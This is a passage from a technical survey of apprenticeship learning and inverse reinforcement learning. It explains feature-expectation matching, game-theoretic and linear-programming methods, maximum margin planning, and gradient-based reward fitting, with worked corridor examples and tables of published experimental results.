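*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that works whenever the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Like the 2000 algorithm for sampled runs, it compares the demonstrator with a growing list of policies and guesses weights that make the demonstrator outperform them by as large a margin as possible. Abbeel and Ng proved that the resulting policy performs almost as well as the demonstrator, but warned that the weights may be wrong.

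### Matching feature expectations

As in 2000, the reward is a weighted sum of features, now written R(s) = w·φ(s). Each of the k features lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features when an agent follows it:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

The value of the policy is w·μ(π), the same weighted sum of these totals. In the three-state corridor, let each feature mark one state and let every run begin in state 1. An agent that always goes right spends one step in state 1, one in state 2 and the rest in state 3. With a discount factor of ½, its feature expectations are (1, ½, ½). Under "seek state 3", with weights (0, 0, 1), the policy's value is ½.

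Now write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that some policy π comes within a distance ε of them. For any allowed weights,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The loss is therefore at most ε whichever reward the demonstrator has. Reward ambiguity does not weaken this bound, because the analyst never has to choose among the candidate rewards.

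The argument doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal either. Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator tries to maximize a reward of this form, "without necessarily succeeding". The learner can match a clumsy driver as easily as a good one, but the inequality bounds the difference in performance in both directions, so the learned policy can't be more than ε better than the clumsy driver.

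### The search for a matching policy

In each round, the max-margin version of the algorithm looks for the weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead t over every policy on its list, which begins with a random policy:

maximize t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π_j) + t for every π_j on the list, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

If t is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the best policy for these weights to the list. Finding w is a quadratic program because the limit on its length involves squares, whereas Ng and Russell had used a linear program. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, though here one group contains only the demonstrator.

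When the algorithm stops, for any given weights, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance. Which one may depend on the weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the policies and pick one with acceptable performance. Alternatively, the designer can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of the individual policies' feature expectations. A second quadratic program finds the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E, and these are within ε of it.

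A mixture may behave very differently from the demonstrator. Suppose a driver spends half of each trip in the left lane and half in the right. A mixture that picks a lane by coin toss before each trip and stays in it has the same average lane use, but it never changes lanes during a trip.

The projection version needs no quadratic program during the search. It keeps a single point μ̄, the best match so far, and uses the remaining difference, w = μ_E − μ̄, as its next guess of the weights. After computing the best policy for w, it moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and that policy's feature expectations.

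In the corridor, the demonstrator always goes right, so μ_E is (1, ½, ½). The initial policy always goes left, so it stays in state 1, with feature expectations (2, 0, 0). The difference gives the first guess at the reward, (−1, ½, ½). Under this reward states 2 and 3 are equally good, so any policy that leaves state 1 for good is a best policy. Suppose the software returns the one that moves back and forth between 2 and 3, with feature expectations (1, ⅔, ⅓). The projection step then gives a second guess proportional to (−1, −4, 5). The best policy for that reward is to go right in every state, which matches the demonstrator exactly. The table also shows what each guess implies once a wall separates states 2 and 3.

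| Round | Guessed weights | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Best behavior from states 1 and 2 with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, ½, ½) | (0, 1, 1) | Go to state 2 and stay there |
| 2 | (−1, −4, 5)/28 | (⅓, 0, 1) | Go to state 1 and stay there |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | Constant | Anything |

The search succeeds in two rounds, but its two guesses differ on whether state 1 is better than state 2. As in 2000, the weights depend on the starting policy and on how the software breaks ties. Once the match is perfect, no difference is left, so the projection version ends with the zero reward.

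Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ).

The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor while that distance exceeds ε.

### How many demonstrations are enough

In practice the analyst estimates μ_E by averaging over m demonstrated runs. Abbeel and Ng showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is at most ε worse than the demonstrator if

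m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The total of one feature over a run, multiplied by 1 − γ, lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m such numbers differs from its true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). Abbeel and Ng require each estimated total to be within ε/(2√k) of the true value, which keeps the overall distance below ε/2 and leaves the other half of the tolerance for the search. Requiring the k features' failure probabilities to sum to at most δ gives the formula.

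The bound on the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, makes this part of the definition of apprenticeship learning. Under this definition, the computing time may grow with the number of states, but the number of demonstrations may depend only on the number of features, the tolerance, the discount factor and the size of the rewards.

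Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step would total 100, and a tolerance of ε = 10 is a tenth of that maximum. With δ = 0.05, the first factor in the bound is 128/0.01 = 12,800 and the second is log(2560), or about 7.85, so the bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations. Even that many guarantees little accuracy. The weights summed to 1 across about six rewarded regions on average, so the demonstrator's total was well below 100 and an error of 10 would be a larger share of it.

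In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. The formula gives a much larger number because it has to hold for even the least favorable environment and demonstrator, and this grid was a much easier case. The bound on the number of rounds is just as loose. For the same k, γ and ε, the inequality in the proof gives about 56,000 rounds, even if μ_E is known exactly. Abbeel and Ng ran their later driving experiments for 30 rounds.

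Abbeel and Ng compared the algorithm with three simpler methods. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. The other two followed a single rule throughout each region. One chose actions as often as the demonstrator had chosen them there, and the other always took the demonstrator's most common action. All three needed far more demonstrations than the algorithm, and the two regional methods never reached the demonstrator's level, because a good route requires different actions within a region. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm, since they scored it by the best policy on its final list, and someone who doesn't know the true reward can't be sure of picking that policy.

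### Five styles of driving

The second experiment used a simulated highway. The car traveled at 25 meters per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or onto the grass on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm learned each style from that single demonstration. After 30 rounds, the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

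A "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. A "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third drove in the right lane and left the road to avoid cars. A fourth drove on the grass on the right side and came back onto the road to hit cars. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The table shows the estimated feature expectation for collisions and some of the weights behind the chosen policy.

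| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions | Weight on right lane | Weight on grass to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right side, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
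| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had reproduced all five styles. Their judgment was qualitative because there was no true reward to score the policies by. They also wrote that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found", although the weights generally made intuitive sense to them.

If the demonstrator crashes less often than the policies found earlier, the weight on collisions tends to come out negative, and a careful driver does crash less often than most policies. The sign therefore tends to be right for any strong and unusual preference. Finer comparisons are less reliable. The driver in the fourth row was supposed to prefer the grass, and the learned policy spent 73% of its time there, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the grass, so anyone who read the lane weights alone would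 conclude that this driver preferred the right lane. The weights on distance, which the published table omits, presumably make up the difference.

### Rewards outside the features

The guarantee covers only rewards that the features can express. Suppose every run in the corridor again begins in state 1, but the analyst has listed only one feature, being in state 1. The demonstrator walks to state 3 and stays there, so its discounted total for this feature is 1. An agent that leaves state 1 and then moves back and forth between states 2 and 3 has the same total, so the algorithm may return either policy.

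The two policies are equally good if the demonstrator only wants to avoid state 1. But if the demonstrator wants to be in state 3, settling there is worth ½ and moving back and forth is worth ⅓, so the learner may lose a third of the value while matching every feature on the list. Later work on maximum entropy offered a rule for choosing among policies that match the features, but a better list of features would address this problem more directly.

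Abbeel and Ng point out that the guarantee weakens gradually when the features are slightly inadequate. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of features by at most e in any state, the value of each policy over an endless run changes by at most e/(1−γ), so the gap between two policies can grow by up to 2e/(1−γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can increase the loss by up to 2 points out of a possible 100. In the corridor example, the only feature is zero in state 3, so e is 1 and the extra loss could be as high as 4. No policy can collect more than 2, so the guarantee rules out no policy.

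More features reduce this risk but require more demonstrations. If each of the grid's 16,384 squares had its own feature, the features could express any reward on states, but the sample bound would rise from about 100,000 runs to about 44 million.

Another difficulty arises if the learner is less capable than the demonstrator. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, interprets the guessed reward as a classifier for distinguishing the demonstrator from the learner. In the post's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. The classifier may then use the star to identify the human, and a program trained to be classified as human may try to collect stars and neglect the score.

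An invented example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the features are the score and the number of stars, and the human averages (0.5, 1). The program can either play for points, averaging (0.5, 0), or chase stars less skillfully than the human, averaging (0, 0.6). The mixture closest to the human's averages chases stars in 98% of games and has an average score of about 0.01. If only the score matters, the program loses nearly all of the 0.5 it could have averaged by always playing for points, which would have equaled the human. The 2004 theorem avoids this case by assuming that the learner acts in the same MDP as the human and can find the best policy for any weights.

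The theorem also doesn't cover a change of environment. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008), Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues used a few demonstrated trajectories to infer how a robotic car should trade off different costs. The car then had to plan paths through parking lots that weren't in the demonstrations. This requires the weights to be roughly right, and matching the demonstrations in the original lot can't ensure that, as the two guesses in the corridor example show.

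### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that a learner with the 2004 guarantee does almost as well as the demonstrator but also "almost as badly". They wanted an algorithm that never does much worse than the demonstrator and does better where it safely can.

To define "safely", they assumed that the analyst knows the sign of every weight. A feature that the demonstrator dislikes, such as colliding, can be turned around into not colliding, so that all weights are zero or positive. The weights also add up to exactly 1. Syed and Schapire then imagined a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst in comparison with the demonstrator. The best the apprentice can achieve is

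v* = max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ],

where the apprentice may also choose a mixture of policies.

Suppose there are two features, the demonstrator's feature expectations are (2, 1), and another policy's are (3, 2). The weights sum to 1, so the other policy's advantage is w₁ + w₂ = 1 whatever the individual weights are. The apprentice can therefore be sure of beating the demonstrator by 1 without knowing the reward. With weights (0.3, 0.7), for instance, the demonstrator scores 1.3 and the other policy 2.3. An algorithm that matches feature expectations would aim for (2, 1) instead of (3, 2).

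The value v* is never negative. By a theorem of John von Neumann, the result of such a game is the same whichever side moves first. If the opponent chooses the weights first, the apprentice can respond with an optimal policy for that reward, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's policy.

A game with one column for every policy is far too large to write down, so Syed and Schapire used the multiplicative weights method of Yoav Freund and Schapire. It starts with equal weights on all features. Each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight in proportion to how far that policy is ahead of the demonstrator on it, so features on which the policy is behind or barely ahead gain relative weight. At the end, the apprentice mixes the policies from all the rounds equally.

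Adding two policies to the example, with feature expectations (5, 1) and (2, 4), shows how the method works. Each is 3 ahead of the demonstrator on one feature and level on the other. Neither guarantees a lead on its own, because the opponent can put all the weight on the feature where the policy is level. Suppose the method halves a feature's weight for each point of lead on that feature. With weights (½, ½), the two new policies tie for best, so the method can pick either, say (5, 1). The first weight then shrinks by a factor of 8, and rescaling gives (1/9, 8/9). Now (2, 4) is the best policy, so the second weight shrinks by the same factor and rescaling returns the weights to (½, ½). The method keeps alternating between the two policies from then on. An equal mixture of them has feature expectations (3.5, 2.5), which is 1.5 ahead of the demonstrator on both features, compared with the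 lead of 1 that (3, 2) guarantees.

The algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to log k, compared with k log k for the earlier one. Syed and Schapire also removed the leading factor of k from the bound on the number of demonstrations. They could allow a larger error per feature because, when the weights add up to 1, the total error can't exceed the largest error on any one feature. With 64 features and the tolerance used above, their formulas give about 17,000 rounds and 14,000 demonstrations. They believed their analysis of the demonstrations also applied to the projection algorithm.

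They also sketched a method for unknown transition probabilities. The apprentice estimates the probabilities from the demonstrations for actions the demonstrator took often enough in a given state, and assumes that every other action leads to a dead state. This keeps the apprentice close to what the demonstrator did, but it also makes the required number of demonstrations depend on the number of states again.

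### A bad driver, or a driver who likes to crash

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms on a three-lane highway with three features. The collision feature was 0 during a collision and ½ otherwise, the road feature was ½ on the road and 0 on the grass, and the speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three speeds. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and didn't care about collisions. Another, the "bad" expert, drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

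| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator and projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Game algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator and projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a variant that needs no demonstrator. It sets μ_E to zero and finds the policy with the best worst-case value. Its results are identical to those from the bad driver's demonstration, so the demonstration made no difference on these measures. The apprentice drove well because the researchers had encoded in the signs of the features that speed is good and that collisions and driving on grass are bad.

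In 2004, Abbeel and Ng had also used demonstrations from a driver who hit as many cars as possible. They regarded this as a driving style and counted their algorithm as successful when it caused collisions at a similar rate. Syed and Schapire regarded nearly the same behavior as incompetence and counted their algorithm as successful when the collisions stopped. The behavior alone doesn't show which view is right. If the bad driver enjoys crashing, the correct weight on the collision feature is negative, so the assumption about signs is false and the apprentice has failed completely by the driver's own reward.

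The two papers also differ over whose reward they use to judge performance. Abbeel and Ng use the demonstrator's unknown reward, whereas Syed and Schapire refer to the environment's true reward, which the demonstrator may pursue badly or not at all. The true reward is the more useful standard for an engineer building a safe car, and the signs are easy to justify because they reflect what the engineer wants. A psychologist who used the same signs would be assuming part of the answer, namely what the subject likes and dislikes.

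One wrong sign can make the apprentice worse than the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator is competent. If the true weights in the numerical example are (−1, 0), the demonstrator's value is −2, while the mixture that the game recommends is worth −3.5. Syed and Schapire advise analysts who are unsure of a sign to include the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. If they do this for every feature, any gain over the demonstrator on one copy is an equal loss on the other. The opponent can then penalize every departure from the demonstrator, so v* drops to zero and the apprentice is back to matching feature expectations.

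### The linear program of 2008

A year later, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solved the same game in a single step. Abbeel and Ng had suggested in 2004 that one might work directly with the rates at which a policy visits states and takes actions. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers belong to some policy exactly when none of them is negative and, for every state s,

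Σ_a x(s, a) = P(s₀ = s) + γ Σ_{s′, a} x(s′, a) P(s | s′, a).

The left side counts the visits to s, and the right side counts the runs that start in s and the transitions into it. The discounted total of each feature is a weighted sum of the x's, so both the constraints and the objective are linear. The program maximizes a number B such that the apprentice's total exceeds the demonstrator's by at least B on every feature. Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of the x's for state s gives the probability of taking a in s.

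The result is an ordinary policy that depends only on the current state, whereas the earlier algorithms returned mixtures. The same division converts any mixture into a policy with the same value. In the corridor, take an equal mixture of always going left and always going right, with every run starting in state 1. Always going left gives a discounted total of 2 steps in state 1, and always going right gives 1. Each has weight ½, so the mixture's total in state 1 is 1 step of going left and ½ step of going right. The converted policy therefore goes left in state 1 with probability 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔, choosing independently at each step. Its expected discounted time in state 1 is 1/(1 − ½·⅔) = 1.5, the average of 2 and 1.

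On grids like those used in 2004, Syed and colleagues measured the time each method took to reach 95% of the demonstrator's value. With 48 by 48 squares and a feature for each square, the linear program took 11 seconds and three versions of the game algorithm took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds. Even with the assumption about signs, the guaranteed lead over the demonstrator is zero on these grids. The agent is always in exactly one region, so the feature totals of every policy have the same sum, and a policy that gains on one feature must lose on another.

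The ranking was different in the driving simulator. Syed and colleagues designed three demonstrators, each optimal on one of the three features and mediocre on the other two. They scored the policies under 10,000 random sets of positive weights.

| Demonstrator is optimal for | Demonstrator's value | Game algorithm | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
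| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods have the same guarantee, yet the game algorithm did better with every demonstrator. The demonstrator is already optimal on one feature, so no policy can beat it there and the guaranteed lead is again zero. Any policy that does at least as well on all three features, including the demonstrator's own, then solves the linear program. Syed and colleagues therefore suspect that the program fails to break ties well among the policies that beat the demonstrator. The game algorithm found better ones in practice, though its theorem does not guarantee this. The analyst no longer has to choose among rewards, but ambiguity remains in the policy because the software still chooses among policies that satisfy the same guarantee.

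### Apprenticeship without a reward

An algorithm may not need to return reward weights if they are only a means to a policy. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) puts the algorithms of 2004 and 2008 into a common framework. Its method uses a class of cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed) to detect differences between the demonstrator and the learner, and adjusts the policy to reduce them, without trying to learn a cost function.

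Apprenticeship learning can also do without the list of features. In his thesis, Syed reduces it to classification, in which a program learns from examples which action the demonstrator takes in each state. This requires almost no assumptions about the reward, since a learner that takes the same actions collects nearly the same reward, whatever it is. How well the learner does then depends entirely on how good the demonstrator is. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) found that a demonstrator known to be good is easier to imitate successfully, which could greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. To use this result, the analyst must already know that the demonstrator is good at the task, and so must have some idea of what the task is.

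## 2006 to 2007: fitting the demonstrated behavior

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presents a method that learns from a good route an engineer has drawn on one map, so that a robot can plan similar routes on new maps. The method learns how to turn map features, such as slope and vegetation, into rewards. It scores a candidate reward by how closely the best route under that reward matches the drawn one. In 2007, Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári also scored rewards by agreement with the demonstration, but used a different search method. Neither method tests whether the reward it returns is the demonstrator's.

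### A margin that grows with the disagreement

Maximum margin planning starts from a loss, which measures how far a behavior departs from the demonstration. The analyst assigns a nonnegative number l(s, a) to each state-action pair, and the loss L(π) of a policy is the expected total of these numbers. In route planning, the simplest choice is 1 for every square off the demonstrated route and 0 for every square on it, so a route that leaves the demonstrated one for three squares has a loss of 3. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results when the loss rose gradually with distance, so that a route one square to the side counted as nearly correct.

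As in 2004, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and a policy with feature expectations μ(π) has the value w·μ(π). The demonstration has to beat every alternative by at least the alternative's loss:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

A route that differs from the demonstration in one square has to score only 1 point worse, while a route that differs in 50 squares has to score 50 points worse.

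These constraints are not enough on their own. As in the 2000 program, scaling up a reward widens every gap, so the margins would mean nothing unless large weights had a cost. It may also happen that no weights satisfy every constraint. Each demonstration i therefore gets a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which its worst constraint fails. In the simplest version, the problem is to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

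subject to w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every demonstration i and every policy π on its map.

The n maps can have different terrain, starting points and goals, but they share the weights w. The analyst chooses λ, which sets the penalty on large weights relative to the penalty on slack.

If π is the best policy for w, then w·μ(π) is at least w·μᵢ, so the constraint implies that the slack ζᵢ is at least the loss Lᵢ(π). Minimizing the slack therefore minimizes an upper bound on the loss, as Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search*.

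The loss measures how different two routes are, which need not match how much the demonstrator prefers one to the other. Suppose a driver can take either of two equally fast roads on opposite banks of a river. The roads share no squares, so the method requires a wide gap between their scores, though the driver hardly cares which to take. That gap suits a planner meant to follow the drawn route, but it would poorly describe the driver's preferences. Ratliff and colleagues don't claim that it describes them, and call their method "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function".

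### The price of the zero reward

With weights of zero, the constraint becomes ζ ≥ L(π). The zero reward is therefore always feasible, but its slack equals the largest loss of any policy. Another reward is better under this objective only if it reduces the slack by more than it adds in norm penalty.

Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state corridor starts in state 1 and always goes right, so that μ_E is (1, ½, ½). Each step to the left has a loss of 1, discounted like the rewards. Always going left has the largest total loss, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the zero reward receives a penalty of 2.

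With λ = 1, the reward (−1, ½, ½) minimizes the sum of the norm penalty and the slack. It gives the demonstrator a value of −½ and an agent that always goes left a value of −2. The difference is 1½ and the constraint requires 2, so the slack is ½. The norm penalty is ½(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ¾, which brings the total to 1¼. The smallest weights that meet every constraint without slack are (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3), and their norm penalty of 2⅓ exceeds the zero reward's total.

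| λ | Reward returned | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Best behavior from states 1 and 2 with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/22 or less | (−4/3, −1/3, 5/3) | (0, ⅓, 1) | Go to state 2 and stay there |
| Between 3/22 and 0.9 | In between | (0, b, 1), with b from ⅓ to 1 | Go to state 2 and stay there |
| 0.9 or more | (−1, ½, ½)/λ | (0, 1, 1) | Go to state 2 and stay there |

The reward shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, because a squared penalty is negligible for very small weights. The 2000 program, which penalized absolute values, returned zero for large λ. Here every λ implies that state 2 is better than state 1, even if the demonstrator's reward is (0.4, 0, 1), which makes state 1 better.

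The result also depends on the loss. For general MDPs, Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalizing either actions that differ from the demonstrator's or visits to states that the demonstrator never enters. The demonstrator in the corridor enters all three states, so the second loss is zero for every policy. The zero reward then satisfies every constraint with an objective value of zero.

### Planning with the loss added

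Each policy has its own constraint, and there are too many to list. But if the demonstration satisfies the constraint for the policy that maximizes w·μ(π) + L(π), it satisfies all the others. Because the loss is a sum over steps, an ordinary planner can find this policy once the analyst adds l(s, a) to the reward. During training, this addition raises the score of every departure from the demonstration.

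The slack is exactly the amount by which this policy beats the demonstration, so it can go straight into the objective:

(1/n) Σᵢ ( max over π of [w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] − w·μᵢ ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This function is convex, but it has kinks where the maximizing policy changes, and at a kink there is no gradient. The algorithm uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any flat surface that touches the function at that point and lies on or below it everywhere else. For a single demonstration and a step size α, the update is

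w ← w − α( μ(π*) − μ_E + λw ),

where π* is the policy that the planner returned with the loss added. The update raises the weight of a feature if the demonstration has more of it than π* does.

The search starts at w = 0. In the corridor, the first plan is to go left forever, with feature expectations (2, 0, 0). If α and λ are both 1, the update gives w = (−1, ½, ½). The next plan is the same, but the terms in the bracket now cancel, so the search ends. The projection algorithm's first guess in the corridor was also (−1, ½, ½). Without the added loss, a planner using this reward might again move back and forth between states 2 and 3. That behavior has a loss of ¼ + 1/16 + … = ⅓, within the limit of ½ set by the slack.

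Ratliff and colleagues also gave a guarantee for a learner that plans a route on one map after another and sees the correct route after each attempt. If some weights w* satisfy every constraint and the features in each state have length at most 1, the total loss over n maps is at most

‖w*‖ √( n(1 + ln n) ).

If w* has length 5, the average loss per map is at most about 1.2 after 100 maps and 0.16 after 10,000. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the maps, but it would if every wrong route had to score worse than the demonstrated one by the same margin, however small or large its error. The guarantee covers agreement with the demonstrated routes, which many different weights could achieve.

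### Routes on overhead images

In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues divided maps into squares, allowed moves to the eight neighboring squares, and planned routes with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For the first experiment, they derived features from one satellite image by sorting its colors into five classes and adding smoothed copies to capture each square's surroundings. They trained the planner on a single route drawn on one part of the image, then had it find routes on another part. The planner followed roads if the example route had followed a road, and kept to the trees if the example had gone through trees.

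On the project page *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues describe the second example as a clandestine trip under the cover of foliage. The reward contains only color classes, so it would fit someone looking for shade just as well.

In the second experiment, the features came from a helicopter survey with a laser scanner and included elevation, reflectance, color and local shape. On ground not used in training, the planned routes often matched the desired ones. Where they didn't match exactly, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

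The researchers tried two alternatives on the same data. The first was a classifier that predicted the next square correctly in 70% to 85% of cases but produced poor routes. Even at 85%, it would get twenty steps in a row right only 4% of the time, assuming independent errors. In the second, a trainer who had already seen the costs learned by maximum margin planning marked regions of low, medium and high cost, and a regression learned costs from these labels. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the routes planned on them were significantly worse. A reward can thus look sensible on a map and still have the wrong proportions, so caution is warranted when the only check on a learned reward is whether it makes intuitive sense.

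Most of these results are pictures of routes, along with a graph of the loss on held-out terrain, so they don't show how often the planner failed. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008), Silver, Bagnell and Stentz extended the method to nonlinear costs and tested it on a larger scale, using it in more than 150 kilometers of driving by an autonomous vehicle through natural terrain.

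### Adjusting a reward until its policy fits

The second method appeared in 2007. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, measure the disagreement between policies directly:

J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ( π_θ(a | s) − π_E(a | s) )².

Here d(s) is the share of time that the demonstrator spends in state s, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and π_θ is the policy computed from a reward with parameters θ. The data contain little information about states that the demonstrator avoids, so adjusting the policy directly to reduce this error would leave gaps. Adjusting the reward fills them, because the planner computes an action for every state.

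Reducing J step by step requires knowing how the policy changes with the reward, and this relationship isn't smooth. In the corridor with reward (a, 0, 1), an agent in state 1 can walk right, which is worth a + ½, or stay, which is worth 2a. As a rises past ½, the best action switches abruptly from walking right to staying. The optimal value is the larger of the two, so it has a kink at a = ½, where its slope goes from 1 to 2.

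Neu and Szepesvári smoothed the abrupt change with a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and a large β makes the best action nearly certain. They assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, so they used the formula as a computational device, not as a theory of human error.

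Using a Boltzmann policy still affects which rewards fit. The zero reward now makes all actions equally likely, which in the corridor gives an error of (½)² + (½)² = ½. The scale of the reward now matters too. With β = 1 and reward (0, 0, c), the policy goes left from state 1 with a probability of 44% when c = 1 and 8% when c = 10. The demonstrator never goes left, so increasing c always reduces the error. Neu and Szepesvári remark that policies of this kind force a unique solution when the demonstrator is deterministic, but the corridor has no best reward unless the reward's size is limited.

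Q* still has kinks after the policy is smoothed. The researchers proved that Q* can't change faster than a fixed rate as the parameters change, which implies that it has a derivative at almost every parameter setting. This derivative is the value of an optimal policy for the current reward, calculated with the policy held fixed and the reward replaced by the reward's derivative. In the example, the derivative of the reward with respect to a is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, so the policy's value is its discounted time in state 1. That value is 1 for an agent that walks right and 2 for one that stays, which are the two slopes at the kink. Both policies are optimal there, and both slopes belong to the subdifferential, the set of slopes of lines that touch the curve at that point from below. The algorithm can therefore use whichever optimal policy the planner returns.

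### What natural gradients do to the ambiguity

Many parameter settings produce the same policy, so equal steps in the parameters can change the policy a great deal in one direction and not at all in another. A natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes. If h′ is the table of derivatives of the policy's probabilities with respect to the parameters, the algorithm replaces the ordinary gradient ∇J with

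(h′ᵀh′)⁺ ∇J.

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which works like an inverse but gives no movement in directions that leave the policy unchanged. With very small steps, the policy follows the same path however the analyst rescales or recombines the parameters.

This keeps the ambiguity from affecting the search but doesn't resolve it. Suppose that on the training map every paved square is gray and every gray square is paved. The policy then depends only on the combined reward from the two features. If both features are recorded as 0 or 1 and the search starts from zero, each feature ends up with half of the reward for being on a road. If the analyst records paving as 0 or 10 instead, paving accounts for 100/101 of that reward and grayness for 1/101. The search passes through the same policies in both cases. On a new map with bare gray rock, however, the first reward function gives the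 rock half the reward of a road, while the second gives it only 1/101.

When two features explain the demonstrations equally well, the norm penalty in maximum margin planning divides the reward between them according to their scale, so the demonstrator's apparent preferences depend on the units of measurement. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff and colleagues, acknowledges that the linear version of their method is sensitive to feature scaling, since a feature with ten times the range needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect.

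### Grid worlds and sailing

Neu and Szepesvári's criticism of the 2004 algorithm also concerned scaling. Suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the learner's are (−0.1, 1). If the two features matter equally, the learner obtains 90% of the demonstrator's reward. If the first matters twenty times as much as the second, the demonstrator's reward is still 1 but the learner's is −1. A near match on feature expectations guarantees good performance only if the analyst has scaled the features roughly according to how much the demonstrator values them.

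They tested this on 10 by 10 grids where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a random combination of five random features, and the data were ten 100-step runs by an optimal agent. They compared the max-margin algorithm of 2004 with plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, which adapts its step sizes. The table shows the mean error J.

| Features given to the algorithm | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients | Max margin (2004) |
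|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

For the second row, they mixed the features with a random matrix, after which some weights could still express the true reward exactly. Plain gradients did best on the original features but much worse after the mixing, while natural gradients did no worse. For the third row, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so that in general no weights could express the true reward exactly. Natural gradients and RPROP again had small errors. The researchers scored the 2004 algorithm by the best policy it found in 100 rounds, which favored it, but the comparison also put it at a disadvantage because it was designed to match feature expectations rather than individual actions.

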